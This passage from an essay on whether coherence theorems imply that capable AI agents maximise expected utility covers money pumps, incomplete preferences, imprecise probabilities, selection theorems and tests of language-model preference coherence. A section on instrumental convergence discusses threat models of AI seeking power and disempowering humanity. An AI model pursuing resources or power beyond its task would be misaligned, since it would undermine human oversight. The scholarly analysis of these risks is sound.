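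The agent will hold L₃ if a fair coin lands heads and L₂ if it lands tails. After the toss, it can pay $2 to swap L₃ for L₄, or L₂ for L₁, and it will want to swap in either case. But before the toss, its chances are 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing, whether it plans to make both swaps or neither. Since it foresees that it will pay $2 for no overall improvement, it pays $1 in advance to avoid the offers.

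Neither pump supports the full axiom, under which the agent must prefer the chance of X. The agent might instead have a preferential gap, which Gustafsson rules out only by assuming completeness. Both pumps also assume Decision-Tree Separability, which Thornley's policy for protecting preferential gaps already violates.

Continuity is the axiom most closely tied to completeness. Dubra proved in 2011 that if an agent's preferences satisfy independence and include at least one strict preference, any two of the following conditions imply the third.

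- Completeness.
- The Archimedean condition: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does after we mix a small enough chance of any C into A.
- Closedness: if the agent ranks a mixture of A and C at least as high as B for a series of probabilities that approach a limit, it also does so at the limit.

The difference between the two continuity conditions is therefore easy to miss when preferences are complete and satisfy independence. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) points out that the Archimedean condition is in general the weaker of the two, even when preferences are complete and transitive.

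An agent with preferential gaps that satisfies independence has to violate one of the continuity conditions. Suppose it judges jobs by pay and enjoyment, and prefers one job to another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in the other. It prefers a job that scores 4 for pay and 1 for enjoyment, or (4, 1), to one that scores (3, 1). But if we add even a tiny chance of a job that scores (0, 0) to the first option, its expected enjoyment falls below 1 and the preference becomes a gap. This violates the Archimedean condition, which requires the preference to survive if the added chance is small enough.

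The agent could instead prefer a job only when it is better in both respects. It would then prefer a chance p of a (4, 2) job, with a (0, 0) job otherwise, to a certain (3, 1) job whenever p is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4, the expected pay is equal, so the agent has a gap and the rule violates closedness.

The multi-utility theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok uses a closedness condition. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) shows that several versions of this condition are equivalent given a strong form of independence. An agent that has gaps in its preferences and fits the multi-utility representation therefore satisfies closedness and independence, but must violate the Archimedean condition, which is close to the continuity axiom in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

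## What expected utility maximisation does and does not predict

Even if the theorems showed that we could represent every capable AI agent as maximising the expectation of some utility function, we would still need to know something about an agent's function to predict what it would do. If any function is allowed, the conclusion may not rule out any behaviour.

### A utility function for twitching

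Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a way to describe any agent as an expected utility maximiser. An agent's policy specifies what it will do after every possible history of events. Shah uses a utility function that gives the agent one point whenever it acts as its policy specifies and no points otherwise. A robot that only ever twitches maximises expected utility under this function, because it earns a point at every step.

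The recipe needs a small change if what the agent does affects how long it lasts. Suppose the robot breaks after three steps if it twitches constantly, but lasts for ten if it holds still once. At one point per twitch, constant twitching scores 3 and holding still once scores 9, so constant twitching no longer maximises utility. We can fix this by scoring whole histories instead of single steps, with 1 for every history in which the agent follows its policy throughout and 0 for all others. Constant twitching then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, even if the robot's surroundings are unpredictable, because every history it might produce scores 1.

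Shah uses the recipe to separate expected utility maximisation from goal-directed behaviour, which roughly means consistently acting to bring about particular results. Most of the familiar worries about maximisers are really about goal-directed agents. For example, a powerful agent with a slightly wrong utility function need not cause the catastrophe that people fear. The function's only error might be that it gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which someone stubs their toe.

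Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent robot just to twitch, but that is a fact about what people want from their machines, and none of the theorems imply it. Shah also expects an agent that contains an explicit utility function to usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But the conclusion of the coherence argument is only that some utility function fits the agent's behaviour.

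### Deciding in advance what counts as waste

Defenders of the argument reply that the theorems do rule out some behaviour once we say what the agent is trying to get. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants to save as many lives as possible. His options include a liver transplant that costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, and a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three.

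Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten of these machines. He could have saved 30 lives for the same money. No single price for a life is consistent with his choices, since paying for the transplant implies a price of at least $1,000,000, while refusing a machine implies a price of no more than about $33,000. Robert doesn't have to value money for its own sake, because a dollar matters to him for what else it could have bought.

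This is a real prediction, but it depends on counting all lives equally. The transplant patient, Johnny, is five years old. If the machines would save adults, and Robert values a child's life more than 30 adults' lives, his choice is consistent. To show that he wasted money, we would need a second choice that conflicts with this one, such as letting a child die to save two adults at the same cost. Reversing both choices would save 28 more adults and the same number of children.

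The more distinctions Robert is allowed to draw, the harder it is to find waste in his choices. If he cares about every patient separately, no reallocation of the money counts as an improvement, because some patient always loses. He wastes something only if he leaves money unspent that could have saved another patient. Shah's recipe takes this to its limit by treating every history as a separate good.

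In the discussion of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth objects to the claim that all behaviour maximises expected utility, replying to Shah that it is true only on a "trivial/uninteresting notion of resources". In his view, agents that have a large effect on the world need resources such as money and energy whatever their goals, so we can work out their other preferences from what they give up to get those resources. If we knew that the robot wanted to keep its battery charged, for example, we could call its twitching wasteful.

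This is a sensible way to study a particular system. Wentworth suggests that biologists might apply the theorems to cells, which have to use energy and scarce molecules efficiently. But this approach doesn't support the general argument about AI, because assuming that an agent wants resources for its projects already assumes that it is roughly goal-directed. Wentworth and Shah ended up largely agreeing about this. The theorems can be informative about a system whose resources we can identify, but we can't use them to infer goals from intelligence alone.

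A defender could try to get the missing assumption from training. If developers reward an AI for its results, they will penalise a strategy that puts effort into going in circles, so training should weaken any preference for doing so. This is a good reason to expect such an AI to care about results, but it depends on how developers trained the AI and would apply even if nobody had proved a representation theorem.

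### States and histories

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, finds that we would rule out too much if we tried to block Shah's recipe by requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, and not on how the world got there.

Ngo starts by noting that the axioms of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem apply to an agent's preferences at one time, among mutually exclusive outcomes, whereas the prediction about AI is about behaviour over time. To connect the two, we have to decide what an outcome is. Suppose a traveller, like Omohundro's driver, goes in a circle between three cities and pays $50 for each leg. A liking for round trips could explain this if outcomes are whole histories. But if outcomes are momentary states, no fixed ranking of the three cities explains why the traveller paid $150 to end up back at the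 start.

States therefore give the argument some content, but Ngo raises two main objections to using them.

- Many reasonable goals are about histories. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in the final year need not contain enough information to settle whether this happened, because records can disappear or be false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest.
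- Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. After the round trip, the traveller is older, may be sunburned and has new memories, so relabelling the outcomes can remove this cycle, as it could with the job contracts.

The second objection is more serious for an unfamiliar AI than for people, because we know much less about what the AI will care about, and the axioms allow it to care about anything. Any theory of behaviour has to ignore some details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we reasonably call the choices inconsistent, although the person now remembers refusing. We can ignore that memory because we know roughly what people care about.

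Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, accepting that this is a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions of coherent behaviour were useful, though he stood by the post's general argument.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than the original argument. Even if the theorems don't guarantee that an advanced AI will be goal-directed, they may reveal a pressure in that direction. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from the same year, acknowledges that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, but still predicts some pressure towards coherence in agents that are already somewhat goal-directed.

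A program that plans delivery routes might usually try to save fuel but sometimes send a van in circles. Because the program already favours saving fuel, it or its developers have a reason to remove the circles, and doing so will make it save fuel more consistently. This explains how a weak goal could become stronger, but not where the weak goal came from. It also gives the twitching robot no reason to change.

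Grace has also asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own preferences, to change. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will buy an apple for $2, sell it for $1 and regard both trades as fair, although it has lost a dollar. By repeating these trades or reversing them, it can move from any sum of money to any other without making a trade it objects to.

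The agent sees a loss when it looks at its money, but not when it looks at the trades. We can't tell it to correct its view of the trades without assuming that its view of the money is right. Grace points out that such an agent could justify becoming less coherent just as well as becoming more coherent. People do seem to become more coherent with time, and she wanted an explanation that would also apply to unfamiliar kinds of AI.

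Pressure from outside is one possible explanation. A company can replace a trading program that loses money, even if the program itself has no preference against losing money. This pressure would favour consistency about things the company values, but perhaps not about anything else. It may also be weaker than it seems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites research on how competitive markets can protect agents whose preferences violate expected utility theory, and on how such preferences can be stable under evolution.

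### Bales on exploitation

Bales's version of the coherence argument has three premises: agents that violate any of the axioms can be exploited by money pumps, advanced AI will not be exploitable, and knowing that an AI will act as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three, but he tries to learn something useful from why each one fails.

#### Does avoiding exploitation require maximisation?

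Bales rejects the first premise because Gustafsson's argument for continuity doesn't involve a guaranteed loss. Bales also doubts that an advanced AI would have to refuse to pay a fixed price to remove a tiny risk. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay to avoid any chance of it.

The AI would not necessarily pay £100 to anyone who promised it an infinite benefit in return, because it would have to consider whether the person was lying and whether it could use the £100 better elsewhere.

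Bales is less worried than Thornley about completeness. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose and wants only a model of an AI's behaviour. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for this purpose, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. He suggests that a better version of the argument could drop continuity and use a less restrictive model, or keep continuity as a simplifying assumption.

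#### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The case for the second premise is that developers will put a lot of effort into making AI systems competent. They will keep the systems that perform best, and AI will help to design better ones. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should remove exploitability.

Bales gives examples of successful institutions that remain exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

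| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A company's board can have cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. For example, a majority may prefer X to Y, a majority Y to Z, and a majority Z to X. Companies still vote this way despite strong competition. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. An intelligent agent notices more differences between options, so it has more opportunities to be inconsistent. Bales admits that these points are only suggestive, since directors, for instance, have to share power and the designer of a single AI does not.

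He then weighs the harm of being exploitable against the effort of preventing it. Exploitable preferences harm an agent only if they are actually exploited, which usually requires someone else who knows about them and has the means and the desire to take advantage of them. Even an agent that satisfied every axiom could fall victim to fraud, threats or a trader with better information, so teaching an AI about the stock market, for example, might be a better use of time than making its preferences consistent.

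Making preferences transitive also has a drawback when an AI designs its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse. This complicates Omohundro's idea that a self-improving system will want to remove its own vulnerabilities, because removing one may commit the system to a different loss.

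Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He would replace the premise with the weaker claim that development will push AI systems towards avoiding exploitation, mainly in situations they often face where exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to Grace's claim about pressure.

#### What could we predict?

The third premise fails for the reason Shah gave. Bales adds that restricting the utility function may not be enough. An observer who can still choose the agent's probabilities freely can explain any behaviour, so we would have to know something about both the utility function and the probabilities.

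We might get this knowledge by studying current training methods, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. But we might then learn more about an AI from this knowledge than from the fact that the AI maximises something. Bales therefore recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models, such as game theory and looser ideas about goals.

### Too hard to compute

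Maximising expected utility exactly can also be impractical. Suppose an agent can accept or reject each of 50 projects. If their values simply add up, it can consider each project separately. But if each project's value depends on which others the agent accepts, it may have to compare 2⁵⁰ combinations, which is more than a quadrillion.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara, who showed that rational choice is tractable for some simple classes of utility functions but not for a large class of others. An agent with one of these harder functions can either approximate the best choice and sometimes violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms exactly but fall well short of the best result by its original function. An agent that cares about results may therefore have a good reason to be somewhat incoherent.

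Yudkowsky replies that we wouldn't notice the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent machine, which is plausible for simple mistakes. Bales similarly allows that expected utility theory could be a good model of a system that only approximates it. This weakens the intractability objection to the prediction, because a good approximation may be enough. But we then have to know which function the system is approximating and where its shortcuts go wrong, and that depends on how its developers built it.

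Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if computing power were unlimited, we could predict little about what an AI will want from coherence alone, since an "agent" that does nothing also maximises some utility function. They suggest we could learn more by studying how particular training methods work, which systems are likely to succeed economically and what a system can do with limited computing power.

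### From maximising to seeking power

The coherence argument usually leads to a warning that advanced AI will seek power. The warning relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, energy and continued existence are useful for almost any goal. But an agent has this reason to acquire resources only if having more would improve its results by its own utility function. The twitching robot maximises expected utility perfectly but gains nothing from extra resources.

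Whether such functions are rare depends on what they assign utility to. Suppose an agent can enter a closed room, which contains three levers that do nothing, or a corridor, which leads to three different cities. If we give each of the four destinations (the room and the three cities) a random utility from the same range, the best one is a city three times out of four. The agent will therefore usually choose the corridor, which keeps more options open.

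Now suppose the random utilities apply to whole histories, including which lever the agent pulls. Three histories start with the room and three with the corridor, so the agent is equally likely to choose either. The agent maximises expected utility in both cases. Its tendency to keep its options open comes from the assumption that it cares about where it ends up.

Alex Turner has proved more general results of the first kind, for agents that give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. Philosophers disagree about how much such results show. J. Dmitri Gallow finds that even randomly chosen desires favour some kinds of choice, including choices that leave more options for later, but thinks this gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems about power-seeking do not establish that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity.

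Neither philosopher's argument implies that AI systems will be safe. Developers don't choose utility functions at random, and they may well train systems to pursue large goals over long periods. An AI whose goal was to win as many chess games as possible, with no limit on time or place, would always benefit from another computer, while an AI whose goal was only to finish one game within an hour on its current machine would gain much less from it. Both could be expected utility maximisers, so we can't tell which kind of goal an AI has just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

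## Theorems that do not assume completeness

The theorems usually cited for the coherence argument either assume that an agent can rank every pair of options or constrain only its beliefs. Other results assume less. Statisticians and philosophers have worked out what consistency requires of an agent with preferential gaps, and some AI researchers have derived results from the pressure on an agent to perform well.

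### Separate prices for buying and selling

Bruno de Finetti, who developed the Dutch book argument, assumed that an agent unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities, C.A.B. Smith questioned this in 1961 and let the buying and selling prices differ. Peter Walley built a large theory of statistical inference on this idea in 1991.

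Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens. An agent buys it at 40 cents or less, sells it at 60 cents or more, and does nothing at prices in between. If it buys *a* tickets at 40 cents and sells *b* tickets at 60 cents, its gain in cents is

60a − 40b if the event happens, and 60b − 40a if it does not.

The two amounts add up to 20(a + b), so they can't both be losses. A bookmaker therefore can't build a Dutch book out of trades that this agent accepts. An agent that bought at 60 cents and sold at 40 would lose 20 cents on each pair of trades whatever happened.

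The agent has a preferential gap between its two prices. It has no preference between the ticket and 50 cents, and it still doesn't buy when the price drops to 49 cents.

The general theory is about gambles, which pay some amount of utility, positive or negative, in each possible state. The gambles an agent accepts are coherent if they meet four conditions:

- it accepts every gamble that gains in all states;
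- it accepts no gamble that loses in all states;
- if it accepts a gamble, it accepts any positive multiple of it;
- if it accepts two gambles, it accepts them together.

Together, the conditions ensure that no combination of accepted gambles loses for sure. An agent's buying prices are coherent if and only if there is a set of probability distributions such that the most it will pay for any gamble is that gamble's lowest expected value across the set. In the example, the set contains every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, though 0.4 and 0.6 alone would give the same prices. De Finetti's theorem is the special case in which the agent accepts one side of every bet, so the set contains only one distribution.

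Beliefs that looked inconsistent can also turn out to be consistent when the agent has separate buying and selling prices. The agent in the earlier election example priced tickets on two candidates at 30 cents each and a joint ticket at 70, and lost 10 cents for sure. Suppose these are only its buying prices, and it sells the single tickets for no less than 40 cents each. The bookmaker now has to pay at least 80 cents for the two single tickets and gets 70 for the joint one, so the agent gains at least 10 cents. Its prices fit a set of distributions that give each candidate a chance of 30 to 40 per cent and the pair a chance of at least 70 per cent.

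This theorem links losses to a representation without requiring completeness, but it assumes a lot about utility. The gambles pay in units that the agent values linearly, and an agent that accepts two bets separately must accept both at once. If the bets were for money, someone cautious about large risks could reasonably accept each bet separately but refuse the two together.

### Gaps in values as well as beliefs

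Walley's theory allows imprecise probabilities but requires precise utilities. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, remove this restriction by allowing gambles over several kinds of prize. They prove that coherent sets of such gambles are equivalent to incomplete preferences that satisfy independence, as long as there is a worst outcome. Preferring one option to another corresponds to accepting the gamble that swaps the second for the first.

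Under the theory, an agent is incoherent if it accepts both swaps in the single-souring money pump, because together they cost a dollar and gain nothing. But "accepting" a swap here means committing to take it whatever else is on offer. An agent with a preferential gap makes no such commitment in either direction, so its preferences are coherent.

Nau describes the utilities that go with such preferences. He starts with a standard set of axioms for choices under uncertainty, by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, and removes completeness. The remaining axioms give something slightly looser than a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. The pairs are like members of a committee who differ in both beliefs and tastes, and the result is looser because the axioms can't exclude averages of the members.

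Suppose two members disagree about the chance of rain and about the utility of a prize, on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1.

| | Chance of rain | Utility of prize | Value of prize if it rains | Value of prize if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Second member | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.5 | ? | 0.34 | 0.16 |

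The last two columns multiply the utility by the chance of that weather. The average member gives each kind of weather a chance of 0.5, and dividing by this gives a utility for the prize of 0.68 in the rain and 0.32 when it is dry, so no single utility fits both. Yet the average member agrees with every preference that the first two share, so the shared preferences alone don't rule it out. Nau proves that at least one member must be an ordinary pair, and that a stronger axiom yields a representation by ordinary pairs alone.

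The philosopher Richard Bradley proved a related theorem in 2017, under the name imprecise Bayesianism. It represents an agent by a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses this theorem as its starting point. All these results describe a consistent agent with incomplete preferences, so they count against the idea that consistency requires a single utility function.

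### Elga's two bets

An agent that avoids every sure loss may still pass up a sure gain. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) offers an agent two bets in a row on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets and that its opinion about H won't change between them.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
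| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

Suppose the agent's probability for H ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. Bet A is then worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. If the agent may refuse a bet whose value could be negative, it may refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5 from taking both.

Bet A amounts to selling 25 of the earlier tickets at 60 cents, and bet B to buying 25 at 40 cents. The agent with those prices would therefore take both bets and collect the $5. But if someone offered to sell it a ticket at 45 cents and to buy one from it at 55, it would refuse both offers and miss a sure 10 cents. Elga notes that such a pair of bets exists for any agent with an imprecise probability.

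The theory of desirable gambles requires the agent to accept the two bets as a package, since the package always pays, but does not require it to accept either bet alone. Lederman's fruit trades have the same structure. Elga thinks that a perfectly rational agent would take at least one bet, and argues that no good rule for imprecise probabilities guarantees this.

Some rules permit both refusals, and a few of their defenders accept this. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a generous bet, and replied that cowards may be rational. Elga finds the double refusal absurd but admits he has no further argument against it.

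The agent could instead follow a rule of betting according to the midpoint of its range, here 45 per cent. It would then take both bets. But it would also have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, even though it has a range because the evidence supports no exact number.

Under another rule, the agent narrows its beliefs each time it acts. An agent that refused bet A would raise the bottom of its probability range to 60 per cent, and would then accept bet B. Elga objects that someone who chose to wear a rain poncho would thereby become confident of rain, even though that choice is no evidence about the weather.

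The remaining proposals leave the agent's beliefs unchanged and let its earlier choice restrict its later one. An agent that refuses bet A plans to accept bet B, and then does so. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers bet B, the possible payoffs are the same whether or not she has turned down bet A, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in one case and not the other.

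This is Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability applied to beliefs. Dynamic Strong Maximality would imply the advice that Elga rejects, because taking both bets has a higher expected value than refusing both on every probability in Sally's range. Petersen's proofs cover only agents with precise probabilities, but Sally can follow the rule without ever taking a bet that she thinks worse than refusing. Elga may be right that rationality doesn't require her to follow it, but an agent that does misses no sure gain, so the bets don't give it a reason to acquire precise probabilities.

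#### Choosing by the worst case

Elga also mentioned a rule that doesn't refer to the past, under which the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. He wrongly claimed that this rule can permit the agent to refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, defended imprecise probabilities with such a rule. After taking bet A, the agent would take bet B, because a certain $5 is better than bet A's lowest expected value of −$5. After refusing bet A, it would refuse bet B, because $0 is better than bet B's lowest expected value of −$7.50. If it can foresee this, it compares $5 with $0 and takes both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his claim was wrong.

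The errata also mention a drawback: the rule can make an agent pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, can illustrate this. Someone writes a statement about which the agent knows nothing on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before seeing how the coin has landed, the agent gives heads a probability of one half. If the agent sees the statement face up, the coin has landed heads exactly when the statement is true, so the agent's probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1. The same happens if it sees the negation.

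Suppose the agent can now take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before the agent looks, the bet is worth $2.50 to it. After it looks, the worst case is a $10 loss whichever side it saw, so it refuses the bet. It would therefore pay a dollar to bet without looking.

According to the encyclopedia, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele give a more general reply. If Elga's argument worked, a similar argument would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets. A supporter of Gustafsson might accept that conclusion, but would then need the same disputed premise about past choices.

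### What training selects for

A proof that a strategy is wasteful doesn't show that an AI will avoid it. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth acknowledged that coherence theorems don't directly address selection. The theorems show that one strategy dominates another, and we expect selection to favour the better one, other things being equal. He proposed looking for theorems about the kinds of agent that evolution, training or economic competition will produce across a broad range of environments.

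The most developed results of this kind are about beliefs. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which performs well under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025, Richens and co-authors proved a similar result for agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals. A researcher can work out a model of the environment from how such an agent chooses.

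Nayebi (2026) explains in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that these results rely on strong assumptions. They assume that the agent chooses deterministically, can observe the full state of its environment, and has low regret even in the worst case, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average over a set of test goals and allows the agent to choose at random.

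#### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Nayebi's method turns a prediction into a series of bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70 per cent of the time, and a robot must push it ten times. For each number k from 0 to 10, we give the robot a goal. It must choose between "at most k openings" and "more than k" before making the ten pushes, and it achieves the goal if its choice turns out to be right.

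A robot that does as well as possible chooses "more than k" for the seven values from 0 to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards. To estimate the probability, we count the "more than" choices, subtract a half and divide by the number of pushes. This gives 6.5/10 = 0.65 with 10 pushes and 0.695 with 100. With one push, we learn only whether the door opens more than half the time, so a robot with very short-term goals could succeed without an accurate model.

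The robot doesn't have to be perfect. When k is 6, "more than k" is right 65 per cent of the time and "at most k" 35 per cent. A robot that always chose the less likely answer would fall 46 per cent short of the best success rate. A robot that falls only 5 per cent short must choose the less likely answer no more than about 11 per cent of the time.

One version of Nayebi's bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities is roughly

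1.73/√n + 1.5δ,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts and δ is the average regret. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2 per cent, the first two terms come to about 0.047. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities stay the same over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

If the agent sees only part of the environment, we can't in general recover the underlying probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. Nayebi proves instead that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that require clearly different answers on the tests.

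#### Beliefs without a utility function

These theorems leave less room for imprecise beliefs. Suppose the robot's probability that the door opens ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, and it chose arbitrarily whenever that range didn't settle the answer. It might choose "at most 2 openings", which is almost certain to be wrong. Training for general competence would penalise this, so we should expect a capable agent to have fairly precise beliefs about whatever its tasks test, but not necessarily about other matters.

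The theorems don't yield a utility function, because whoever sets the test supplies the goal. A robot trained to open doors and a robot trained to keep them shut would both benefit from knowing the 70 per cent figure. A robot could also be very good at pursuing any goal it was given and still have a preferential gap between two of those goals. To show from these results that an agent maximises a single utility function, we would need a further theorem about which preferences training produces.

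### New attempts at a coherence theorem

Thornley's challenge also prompted people to look for the missing theorem. In *Let's look for coherence theorems*, Valdes (2023) makes the claim precise enough to test. A player with perfect memory makes a series of moves in a game whose result also depends on a hidden state. The player may be unable to compare some outcomes. Domination means the same as in Wald's theorem. The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some prior and some utility function that respects the player's preferences.

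Valdes found a counterexample to the conjecture. The player can pass and get 0, or name any whole number. One number, hidden from the player, yields −1, and every other number yields +1. The conjecture specifies only the order of these outcomes, so −1 might stand for death and +1 for a cookie.

Passing isn't dominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But passing never maximises expected utility. Even if death is a million times as bad as the cookie is good, every prior gives some number a probability below one in two million, and naming that number has positive expected value.

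The example depends on having infinitely many numbers to choose from. A commenter thought it showed only that the definition of domination is too strict, because a player who turns down every risk, however good the odds, is giving up something of value. Valdes replied that we can't use the odds in a theorem that is supposed to prove, among other things, that probabilities exist.

Valdes also states that the conjecture holds for one-turn games, by Wald's complete class theorem, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. The one-turn claim is correct if there are finitely many strategies and states and the player can rank all the outcomes, but it fails if the player has preferential gaps. Suppose the player has a gap between the egg and the album that an extra dollar doesn't close, and has three possible moves.

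| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First move | egg | album |
| Second move | album | album + $1 |
| Third move | egg + $1 | egg |

Neither of the other moves dominates the first, because in one of the states each swaps an egg for an album or the reverse. But no prior and utility function make the first move best. The third move is better in state 1, so the first can match it only if the album has higher utility than the egg. The second move is better in state 2, so the first can match it only if the egg has higher utility, which contradicts the previous condition. If either state had probability zero, one of the other moves would be better. A one-turn game is also a game of fixed length, so the example also settles the open case for players with incomplete preferences.

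If the player knew that the states were equally likely, it could do better by tossing a coin to choose between the second and third moves, as in the earlier argument for using one set of weights. But that argument assumes the probabilities that the conjecture is meant to derive.

#### Values for the final state only

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider a more limited case, in which an agent faces no uncertainty and cares only about the final state of the world. They prove that some patterns of choice are optimal only if every final state has the same value. For example, if an agent can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is, its choices are optimal only if all the states are equally good.

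This rules out Shah's trick of awarding a robot points for each twitch, because nothing before the end counts. The proof needs no trades, adversaries or money pumps, and Wentworth and Lorell extend it to agents that are only approximately optimal. But they acknowledge that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that it starts by assigning utilities to outcomes, which is most of what a coherence theorem should prove.

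The egg and the album show why this matters for completeness. Suppose an owner gets one offer and accepts only something they strictly prefer to what they have. They won't swap the egg for the album or the album for the egg, so if each has a single value, the values are equal. They also won't swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, or the reverse, so those values are equal too. All three final states then have the same value, as if the owner didn't care which one they ended up with. Yet an owner with the egg would accept an extra dollar, and because they never turn down anything they prefer, they waste nothing by their own preferences.

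### Assumptions and conclusions compared

The only results here that end with a single utility function start by assuming that the agent can rank all the outcomes.

| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Walley's theory of buying and selling prices | Linear utility; an agent that accepts two bets accepts them together | A set of probability distributions |
| Nau | Independence, continuity, a best and a worst outcome | A set of probabilities and utilities, with ordinary pairs only under a stronger axiom |
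| Richens and Everitt; Richens and co-authors | Low worst-case regret, deterministic choices, a fully observed environment | An approximate model of the environment |
| Nayebi | Low average regret on a given set of tests | An approximate model, or memory of whatever the tests require |
| One-turn case in Valdes | Finitely many strategies and states; all outcomes ranked | Some prior and utility function for every undominated strategy |
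| *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* | No uncertainty; one value for each final state | Some patterns of choice are optimal only if all final states are equally good |

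## How coherent the preferences of language models are

The coherence argument predicts that AI systems will become more coherent as they become more capable. Researchers have begun to test this by asking language models of different sizes thousands of questions about what they prefer.

### Fitting a utility function to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. A model had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

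No utility function exactly fits a model whose answers vary, so the researchers used a formula that allows for noise, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives x an 84 per cent chance. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the recorded answers, and the researchers check how well these predict comparisons they left out of the fit.

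The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles were also rarer in larger models, and appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples of outcomes that the researchers sampled from the largest ones. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole and compared it with the expected utility calculated from its prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. This is a real test of expected utility because they used Thurstone's formula to calculate the distances between utilities from how much the answers varied, and the resulting scale need not match one based on choices between gambles.

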